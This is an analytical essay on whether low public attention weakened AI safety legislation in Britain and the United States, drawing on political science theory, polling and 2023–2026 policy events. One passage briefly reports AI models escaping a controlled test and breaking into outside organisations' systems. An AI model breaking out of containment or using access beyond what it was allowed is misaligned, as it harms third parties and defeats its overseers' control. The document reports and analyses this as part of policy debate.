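Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why business often writes the rules when the public pays little attention. Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. The rules determine who controls large companies, but few voters follow the issue. Managers' organisations generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in government.

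In his explanation, companies can influence policy without bribery or even large donations. Politicians gain no votes by spending months learning takeover law, and newspapers gain no readers by covering it closely. Both therefore rely on people who already know the subject, most of whom work for companies. Much of the detail is settled in working groups that include managers, or left to voluntary codes. Lobbyists do not have to overcome public opposition, because nobody has mobilised the public.

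Culpepper's theory predicts that business influence falls as the public cares more about an issue, even if companies spend just as much on lobbying. When executive pay angered voters, politicians had something to gain by opposing managers, and journalists had a reason to learn how pay worked. Expertise mattered less because the argument was now about fairness.

Frontier AI has most of the features that make quiet politics likely. The subject is technical, companies know far more about their models than outsiders do, and AISI depends on their voluntary cooperation. But AISI's own technical staff make the British government less reliant on companies for expertise, though not for access. AI companies also want different things, so it is less clear what would count as a victory for business. Culpepper's evidence comes mainly from one area of policy in four countries, and the managers he studied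 may have lobbied unusually hard because they were fighting for control of their own firms.

### Whose opinion counts?

Even on issues that get attention, politicians may listen more to some people than to others. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American federal policy, mostly from 1981 to 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated what people on middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile wanted, and where major interest groups stood.

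In Gilens and Page's analysis, the opinions of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well on their own. But the estimated effect of those opinions fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, once the analysis also accounted for affluent people and interest groups. The estimated effects were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The political system also tended to keep existing policy in place. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

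Critics replied that the two income groups wanted mostly the same things. Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 proposals where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical model could badly understate the influence of ordinary citizens because their opinions overlap so much with those of the affluent. Gilens answered that the affluent do much better when the gap between the groups is wide, and that people who get what they want because richer people want it too have not influenced policy.

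The critics are more convincing about how often ordinary people lose, but Gilens has a fair point about causes, because when two groups agree, both appear to win whichever one politicians listen to. On AI, the highly educated, well-paid professionals in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had a weaker preference for safety than other people, but they probably still leaned towards it. If so, a government that listened only to the affluent would have little reason to reject AI safety policy as a whole, though it might be slower to accept rules that held back innovation.

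### Where AI differs

Rasmussen and colleagues chose issues that national governments could decide. A British government can ban smoking in bars, but it cannot make an American company send it a model that the company has not released in Britain. Public pressure could therefore change what ministers ask for and still have little effect on what they get. In a study that compared only opinion and results, it would look as if ministers had ignored the public.

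Most of the studies also treat policy as fixed until a politician changes it. A smoking ban passed in 2007 still has roughly the same effect ten years later, but an AI law that covers models above a certain size may miss dangerous ones after two years because developers have learned to make smaller models more capable. In the thermostat model, this would lower P without a vote in Parliament. The public might not notice, since the law would still exist and ministers could truthfully say they had kept it.

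The polling record on AI is also short. The ONS series goes back only to 2023, while Wlezien had 15 years of comparable answers about defence and still had to interpret them carefully. Researchers could learn more, and sooner, by repeating the New Mexico experiment with members of several parliaments before votes on AI bills.

### What makes a policy last

A policy can be weakened after it is adopted. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) traces what happened to major American reforms after they became law. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks and used the money to lower tax rates. Both parties and most economists praised it, but over the following years Congress brought back tax breaks and raised the rates. Each break had a group that strongly wanted it, while the benefits of a simpler system were spread so thinly over taxpayers that few organised to defend it.

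Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, and the reform lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, so companies no longer had an office to ask for the old protections. Airlines reorganised their routes around large hub airports and spent heavily on the assumption that the new rules would stay. By the time some people regretted the change, reversing it would have cost many companies money. Patashnik concluded that a reform survives if it changes institutions and gives organised groups a stake in keeping it, and that the popularity of the original idea matters much less.

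One weakness of this account is that it relies on hindsight. Any policy that has lasted 20 years will have supporters who benefit from it, and it is easy to conclude that they saved it. The theory is more useful if researchers identify the likely defenders when a policy begins and then see whether it survives. AISI would have few likely defenders. The public benefits if testing prevents an attack, but nobody can point to an attack that was prevented. AI companies may value AISI's advice, but they could get some of it from private testers instead.

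A law could create groups with strong reasons to defend it. If Parliament required independent tests, testing firms would depend on that requirement for income. Developers that had already paid to comply would have reason to object if a cheaper rival avoided the same costs. Insurers might come to rely on the test results to set prices. But these groups would also have reason to shape the rules in their favour, for example by making tests so expensive that new companies could not enter the market. A policy with powerful beneficiaries may therefore survive after it stops improving safety.

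The Climate Change Act has some of this protection. It set legally binding targets and created an independent committee that reports to Parliament on progress. Investors in wind power have also built businesses partly on the expectation that Britain will keep cutting emissions. The Act remained in force through several changes of prime minister. But in 2025 the Conservatives, who had helped to bring it about, promised to repeal it, and a new majority in the Commons could do so.

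The thermostatic model also suggests that if an AI law satisfied people, their demand for more regulation would fall just as companies began to feel the law's costs and ask for exemptions. Public pressure could therefore help pass the law but be largely absent when it needed defending.

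## Did low public attention weaken Britain's AI safety agenda?

Low public attention probably made it easier for British governments to put off a law on frontier AI, but it does not seem to be the main reason for the delay. Accounts from the time point to economic growth, relations with Washington and a fight over copyright. Low attention also does not explain why ministers launched the agenda in 2023, when few people in Britain ranked AI among the leading dangers, or why they kept funding AISI while the law stalled. The government took a harder line in late 2026, after cyberattacks and expert warnings, with no sign that AI had become a leading issue for voters. Britain still had no law on frontier AI at the start of December.

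### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations for the delay could be true at once, since a minister who wants to please Washington may also be short of parliamentary time. But they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Voters pay little attention | Ministers drop promises without losing support, cheap programmes are as vulnerable as laws, and policy revives once more voters name AI as an important issue |
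| Growth comes first | Ministers resist rules that cost companies money but keep safety work that they can present as good for business |
| Pressure from the United States | Britain softens its position around Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 and avoids rules aimed at American companies |
| The copyright dispute | Ministers avoid any AI bill that Parliament could amend to protect artists |
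| Too little parliamentary time | Other bills of similar size wait just as long |
| Dependence on foreign companies | Voluntary testing survives, but compulsory powers never arrive |

Low attention is the hardest of these explanations to confirm from what politicians say. A minister may tell a reporter that a bill would scare off investors, but is unlikely to admit dropping it because nobody would notice, so the lack of such an admission is only weak evidence against this explanation. Comparing the AI bill with promises that the same ministers kept is more useful.

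### An agenda that voters had not asked for

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government proposed that existing regulators should oversee AI without a new law. Within weeks it allocated £100 million to a taskforce on the most capable models, which became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the same month. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several leading developers made a voluntary commitment to let governments test new models before release.

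Public demand is unlikely to have started Britain's AI safety agenda. In mid-2023 only 17% of people picked AI from YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction. Experts and executives were much more alarmed. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, days before all three signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Even if Sunak's government expected public worry about AI to grow, it probably didn't act early to win votes. His party was far behind Labour in the polls, and a summit on frontier AI was an unlikely way to win back people who were worried about bills and hospital waiting lists.

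Low attention may help explain why the agenda had no legal force. Few voters would have noticed that AISI, the new institute for testing models, had no right to obtain them. Sunak gave a different reason shortly before the summit. He said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. AISI existed to supply that understanding, so his case for waiting should have weakened as the institute hired experts.

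### Labour kept half of its promise

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised, in a single sentence, to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people).

After Labour won the election, the King announced only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation on the most powerful models, and the government's list of planned bills did not include an AI bill. In November 2024 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would come within the next year and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

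The AI bill did not come. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing three Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed it to align Britain with Trump's new administration and did not want to make the country less attractive to AI companies. In June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year because ministers wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright.

These reports are the most direct evidence of why the bill stalled, and they don't mention voters. But they rely on anonymous sources, who may have found Trump convenient to blame. The timing also limits how much of the delay he can explain, because ministers had planned to publish the bill before Christmas 2024, about a month before he took office. He had won the election in November, though, so they could have been preparing for him.

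The government's enthusiasm for growth is better documented. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, accepted all 50 recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which called for more data centres and faster adoption of AI. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. He also recommended that the government keep supporting AISI, so he evidently saw no conflict between testing models and attracting the companies that make them.

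The copyright dispute shows that a policy can have powerful defenders without being a leading issue for voters. The government had proposed letting developers train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against this, and in the spring of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to protect them. Copyright was no more prominent than AI in polls about the country's important problems. But artists were organised and famous, had allies in the Lords, and knew what they stood to lose, all advantages that people who might one day suffer from an AI disaster lack.

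The other half of the manifesto sentence fared much better. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on 12 October 2026, Narayan (2026) listed the ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent among his achievements as a minister. He also took credit for announcing a ban on social media for under-16s and for standing up to "the richest man in the world", apparently Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok had produced such intimate images.

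This comparison is the best evidence that attention matters. The same government legislated where the harm was visible and people were angry, even when that meant confronting a powerful American, so American pressure and dependence on foreign technology did not rule out every law. But the two cases differ in more than public attention. Almost nobody defends sexual deepfakes in public, and banning them costs the economy very little, while rules on frontier models could drive away investment. The deepfake ban might have been easier to pass even if voters had cared equally about both issues.

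### A new name, with growth in the title

Kyle renamed AISI on 14 February 2025, three days after an international AI summit in Paris. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. The British government objected that the text did not deal well enough with national security, which suggests that it still cared about dangerous AI.

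The official announcement of the new name began "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth", and the government published it together with an agreement to work with Anthropic. Ministers were publicising the change rather than hoping it would go unnoticed. The timing is consistent with American pressure, and the title is consistent with the growth explanation. Low public attention adds little to these explanations, except that it made a public campaign against the change unlikely.

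The change also may not have weakened AI safety policy. AISI gave up work on bias but kept its work on the most serious dangers, which are closer to what its founders feared. Ordinary people lost more, because AISI moved further from the harms they mention most often, such as fake news. If ministers had been following public opinion, they would probably have narrowed AISI's mandate toward those harms instead.

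### Why AISI kept its money

Britain spends £66 million a year on AISI, although a programme that few voters have heard of should be easy for a finance ministry to cut. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth as much. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was also backing AISI's alignment project, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). The project will distribute up to £15 million for research on how to keep advanced AI controllable and make it follow human instructions.

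10 Downing Street reports that the 2026 Budget added £500 million to the previous spending review's £200 million for measures including frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not give AISI's share, and cyber defence for thousands of public buildings could easily take up most of the total. Still, it gives no sign that the government is cutting back its safety work.

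AI companies have more reason to lobby against legislation than against funding for AISI. AISI places little burden on them and gives them free advice from people with access to secret intelligence, whereas a law could force them to hand over a model or delay its release. When few voters are watching, the outcome depends on who else cares, so low public attention can help an institute survive as well as cause a bill to fail.

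Dependence on foreign companies explains this pattern just as well. Ministers can pay British scientists without anyone's permission, but they need American firms' cooperation to get access to unreleased models. That cooperation has been erratic. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations given access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI was later excluded from Mythos 5.1 and then returned to testing the latest models, and British public opinion had no obvious part in either change.

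In the same exchange, the minister said the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI capabilities, with £500 million for AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. That is about 24 times AISI's annual budget, although the money probably covers several years. Ministers say the spending is meant to promote both growth and independence from foreign suppliers. If it works, a future government might be less afraid of upsetting American companies, but it would also have to worry about upsetting British ones.

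### Parliament took an interest before most voters did

Superintelligence had come up in Parliament well before the incidents of summer 2026. In a written answer from December 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan, then a junior minister, told MPs that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that its possible development "must be taken seriously". By autumn 2026 he was in the cabinet.

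The Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026, when only 2% of people mentioned AI or technology to Ipsos. Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, took the second debate as a sign of growing concern, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). She also thanked ControlAI for its support. Members of the Lords do not face elections, so they can take up a subject that few voters are thinking about, but they also can't offer ministers electoral support in return.

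The government's plans did not change. On 16 July, the month in which Burnham became prime minister, a Lords minister answered a question about AI legislation by promising a "regulation for growth Bill". According to Westminster Brief's transcript, the minister said the bill was meant to make sure that regulation drove the growth needed to seize the opportunities of AI. On safety, the minister pointed to AISI. The answer makes the government's priorities clear. It also weakens the excuse that Parliament had no time, because ministers had room for a bill on regulation and chose to make it about growth.

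### The superintelligence bill

Later in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet, and did not think the models had deliberately tried to escape.

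On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The incidents probably helped him find supporters, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that day cannot have prompted the bill, because MPs have to book a slot in advance.

Mondaq explains that the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, defines superintelligence as any AI that could seriously damage British security because it can displace human authorities, get round them or make them ineffective. This definition avoids having to measure intelligence, but a regulator would still have to recognise such a system before anyone had built it. The bill would therefore also let officials monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could help someone to develop superintelligence. How much the bill interfered with ordinary AI research would depend largely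 on how broadly officials interpreted that term.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the lawmakers included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and members of Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

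The refusal fits the view that low public attention weakened the agenda, since ministers could turn down a cross-party group without much fear of losing votes. But it is weak evidence that Labour retreated, because the party had promised rules for powerful models, not a ban on a technology that does not yet exist. A minister could sincerely want the rules and still think the ban unworkable.

On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, which is much closer to ordinary regulation than Sobel's bill. The government's failure to produce even a milder bill is better evidence of its priorities than its rejection of Sobel's.

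### Ministers explain why they have no bill

Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan claimed at Labour's party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

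Lawyers disagreed about the copyright part. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains a model on copyrighted work without a licence risks a lawsuit, but it can legally train one on licensed work or its own material. The closest British test case is *Getty Images v Stability AI*, in which a picture agency sued the maker of an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

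That case shows a larger flaw in Narayan's argument. A company can train a dangerous model in Texas and sell it in Manchester, so a rule that discourages training in Britain would not protect anyone from it. In 2025 the government had also cited the copyright dispute as a reason to delay an AI bill, but by 2026 it was citing copyright law as a reason it didn't need one. This change suggests that ministers had other reasons for not wanting the bill, though Narayan may simply have been improvising in an interview.

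In his speech on 12 October, he took the public mood more seriously. He said people had recently heard "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees and were right to expect the government to take the warnings seriously. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not name a bill on frontier AI.

Narayan illustrated his approach with the factory inspectors Britain appointed in 1833. He argued that earlier laws against child labour had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so expert institutions mattered as much as legislation. The example works better as an argument for a law, because Parliament created the inspectors by statute and gave them the power to enter mills. AISI has the experts but still needs a company's permission for access.

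### What happened on 13 November?

MPs were due to debate Sobel's bill at its second reading on Friday 13 November, but no account of a debate that day has emerged. On 18 November Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported on a forthcoming debate led by another MP, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru. The word "first" in the headline suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill five days earlier.

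This evidence is inconclusive. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported on 26 October that Lake would demand binding rules in a debate that evening, so either that debate did not count or the later headline was wrong.

Bills like Sobel's usually fail without being debated. He introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills then join the end of a queue for debate on a few Fridays each year, and if one has not reached the front, a single MP can block it by shouting "object". According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them. Lack of time is a good explanation for the fate of Sobel's bill, but not for the absence of a government bill, because ministers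 control most of the timetable.

On the day of Davies' report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its list of ten gaps in British AI safety policy. It proposed remedies including targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. Seven of its 11 members, including the chair, were Labour MPs. The government usually responds to such committees within about two months, so ministers can wait until January to say whether they accept the committee's case.

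### What Burnham announced, and what he left out

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI tools had helped the people behind the previous week's attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. This judgement was based on the speed and nature of the attack, and investigations were continuing. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports his claim that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the numbers, and reports may also have risen because organisations had started looking for signs of AI.

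The other prompt was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their main conclusion, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors said they were highly uncertain about this. They also wrote that existing safety methods had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence these methods would work for much more capable systems.

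Burnham responded with four "guardrails", which he wants the G20 to adopt as a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. They overlap with several of the gaps the committee identified, but most of what he offered was voluntary.

| Burnham's guardrail | Related gap in British law | What the government offered on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | No power to restrict or halt the release of a model | International negotiations |
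| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | No compulsory reporting of incidents by developers | A request to companies to be transparent |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | No legal right to obtain models or verify safety claims | AISI's help for companies that want it |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Too few safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed | International negotiations and better cyber defences |

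The only bill among the measures, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, will require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and will extend cyber rules to data centres and IT providers. After the benefits attack, ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should also cover government services. The bill could make Britain harder to attack, but it regulates the likely victims of AI misuse more than the developers of AI. Peers have been seeking to amend existing legislation to cover AI, which is sensible when the government won't introduce its own AI bill.

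The announcement is mixed evidence of American pressure. Burnham called for international guardrails even though Trump had dismissed the need for them in September. But Burnham made the call through the G20, where the United States can refuse to agree, and he proposed no British law that would bind American companies. The committee had pointed out that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, so there is a practical case for negotiating. A British law could still set conditions for selling their models in Britain.

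### Opinion, incidents or warnings?

Burnham told MPs that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July. No minister has come closer to saying that attention changed the policy, but he did not say whose attention he meant. AI was outside the top five issues in Ipsos' September and November polls, but it had almost certainly become more salient to journalists, MPs and officials. A prime minister who reads about AI every morning may assume that voters are thinking about it too. If so, the policy was a response to what Burnham believed about the public, which the polls only partly support.

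Public opinion may have mattered more in September, although no bill followed. Anxiety about technology had reached a record high, and Burnham promised at his party conference to put AI "centre stage" at the G20. Both came within weeks of the warnings from Coxon and others, so it is impossible to say whether Burnham was responding to the public, to the news that had alarmed the public, or to both.

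Incidents alone had a limited effect. By the autumn, the break-ins disclosed in July had not persuaded the government to legislate, even after reports of AI agents attacking public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was different because it disrupted services that millions of people in Britain rely on. Other British institutions were also warning about AI in November. According to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, the National Cyber Security Centre had warned of a possible AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and the Bank of England had flagged risks from frontier models.

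The attack explains the investigations, the review of departments' defences and the amendment to the cyber bill. It does not explain why Burnham spent so much of his appearance on self-improving AI, because criminals using AI tools to break into a benefits system is almost no evidence of whether humans will lose control of AI. That part of his argument came from AISI and from his conversations with the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he addressed MPs.

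Expert warnings are therefore the best explanation for the new emphasis on control, but AISI is part of the government, and Burnham asked it to publish its letter on the day he appeared before MPs. The letter may have changed his mind, or it may have given him authority for something he had already decided to say. He had chosen AI as a theme for the G20 two months earlier.

Burnham also acted on some warnings and not others. He refused the 70 parliamentarians' request for a law, but responded to AISI's letter with a speech, a committee and a diplomatic plan. Even Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, was asking for more legislation than Burnham was offering. The principles for AI legislation that Amodei had published in November included testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

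Low attention may matter more from now on. Burnham does not have to face a general election until 2029, and the summit he is relying on is a year away. If the attacks and the press coverage subside, he could replace the law that Labour promised in 2024 with a non-binding compact, and few voters would notice.

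## What happened when AI became an election issue in the United States?

AI became a national campaign issue in the United States in 2026, mostly through arguments about data centres, the warehouses of computers that run it. Voters approved dozens of local limits on building them, and Democrats who had campaigned against them won governorships long held by Republicans. AI safety policy changed much less. California and New York had already passed frontier AI laws in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 the White House settled for a voluntary agreement with six companies. There was still no federal law on frontier AI at the start of December.

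### Concern held steady while attention grew

In October 2026, 62% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. The share was roughly the same in August 2025, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA, even though the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's warning both came between the two polls. The polls could detect a change of opinion, because the share who thought the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% to 57% over the same period. Some of the 62% may still have become more frightened, since the question measured whether people held the view and not how strongly they held it.

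Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. But when people were asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Both fears could justify testing frontier models, but the fear of human misuse could also justify policing criminals and limiting military uses.

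Demand for regulation was high well before the autumn. A Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters in mid-May found that 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. Republicans (77%) were almost as likely as Democrats (83%) to choose the public interest. Voters thought industry and government shared responsibility for addressing the issue, with 54% assigning a great deal of it to the technology industry and 51% to the federal government.

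On Quinnipiac's best question about regulation, which mentioned a drawback, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. As in Britain, though, many people may not see slower development as a drawback. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

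Concern about AI is hard to summarise by age because the pattern differed between polls. In the Fox News poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over said regulation was urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, however, adults under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over. This may be because the polls covered different populations several months apart, or because young people worry more about AI but expect less from a law.

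Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. About four in ten adults told AP-NORC they trusted neither party on the issue, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest were split between the two. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Democrats could use that disapproval to attack the president, but they had much less reason to think voters wanted a Democratic plan.

### How many voters had AI in mind?

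The answer ranges from about 1% to more than half, depending on how pollsters asked.

| Poll | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2026 | The most important problem facing the country, without a list | 1% for "advancement of computers/technology" |
| New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | The single most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1% for AI and data centres |
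| Gallup, October 2026 | Importance of 11 issues to the midterm vote | 10th of 11 |
| Pew, October 2026 | Whether each of 16 issues is very important to the vote | 44%, in 11th place |
| Exit poll, November 2026 | Whether AI and data centres were a factor in the vote | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI. The nearest one, advancement of computers and technology, was at 1% in April, August and September and rounded to zero in the other months from January to September. As with the Ipsos figures for Britain, rounding alone could explain the changes, since Gallup (2026) surveyed 1,200 people in July and fewer than six answers would round to zero. Some answers about unemployment may again reflect fear of AI, but only 1% of people gave that answer in September. Even if all of them had AI in mind, the two categories together would have reached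 about 2%, compared with 30% for government and poor leadership.

People also rank AI near the bottom when given a list of issues. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list of midterm issues. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that generally opposes new AI regulation, notes that AI and data centres came tenth of 11, ahead of only climate change.

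AI matters to many American voters but ranks low among their election issues. According to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, while 84% said the same of the economy. Respondents could rate every issue very important. AI scored about the same as abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%), two issues that have divided American parties for decades. Supporters of Democratic candidates were much more likely than supporters of Republicans to call AI very important (54% against 34%). The parties' supporters differ less on whether to regulate AI than on how much it matters to their vote.

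CNN's exit poll had the highest figures: 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote, and 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the total at over half, but the two findings are probably not independent. According to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, a Reuters report, the polling firm SSRS conducted the exit polls for a group of media organisations that included the major television networks and the Associated Press. In those polls, nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. AI came last among the issues in several of NBC's exit polls, according to the Cato Institute.

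*It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, nevertheless argues the opposite, citing the majority who told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue. That majority is real, but "top issue" is too strong because the question let voters call every issue crucial. When voters had to choose one, most named the economy or the state of democracy, according to the Associated Press's survey of about 80,000 voters, reported in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

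It is also hard to say how much AI's importance to voters grew. Gallup's unprompted series hardly moved, and a single exit poll can't show a trend. But candidates wrote AI into their platforms, rival committees spent tens of millions of dollars, and communities put data centres on the ballot. Attention rose much more visibly among politicians than among voters, much as it seems to have done in Britain.

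A few votes can still decide a very close race. On the morning after the election, ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) reported that dozens of votes separated the candidates for the Senate in Mississippi. But many other small groups could also decide a race that close, and a candidate can't know in advance which one will.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by a group of survey researchers. The measures ranged from construction bans to a 180-day moratorium in Maine, though one in Kansas prohibited a type of battery storage rather than data centres themselves.

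The tally of ballot results overstates how much of the country voted on data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that data centre regulation was not on most ballots. The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning rules or required approval for new projects. Measures also tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents are already organised.

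National polls suggest that the results would have been similar in many other places, though probably less one-sided. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans in Gallup's poll opposed an AI data centre in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of voters backed limits on building data centres. The second figure may be lower because the question was not about the respondent's own neighbourhood. People often accept that a country needs prisons or power stations but object to having one nearby.

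Researchers asked 1,000 adults in August 2026 about data centres in their communities, and 65% were opposed. The reasons people gave in their own words had little to do with AI escaping human control.

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Effects on quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

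One of those who distrusted the industry wanted AI "a lot more developed and proven safe" before companies deployed it widely. This is a view about AI safety, and voting against a data centre may have been the only way to express it on a ballot. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to them. Opposition to data centres and distrust of AI therefore overlap, though the 13% suggests that distrust was not the first reason most people thought of.

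A local ban also does little for safety. A town that turns away a data centre does not make anyone test a model, and the company can build in the next county or abroad. The Cato Institute mentions Google's $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia and Elon Musk's renewed interest in putting them in space. Senator Bernie Sanders took the local results as a reason to call for a national ban, which, unlike a local one, might slow the development of frontier AI by making computing power scarcer. A national ban would count as AI safety policy if it aimed to slow development, but a voter who wanted to protect the local water supply has not endorsed that aim.

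The issue divided Republican voters from their leaders more than it divided them from Democrats. Trump strongly supported data centres and told Americans that those who preferred "squalor" should do without them. Yet among Pew respondents who supported Republican candidates, only 14% liked leaders who backed building data centres nearby, while 44% disliked them and 42% were indifferent. Talking Points Memo reports that many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted construction as the election approached. Some politicians therefore responded to voters' opinions, at least in their campaign statements.

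Most Republicans who opposed a data centre in their area still voted Republican, according to CBS News. They are like the 62 people in the hypothetical constituency who want an AI law but will not change their vote to get one.

### What the AI money bought

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the election, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White that puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

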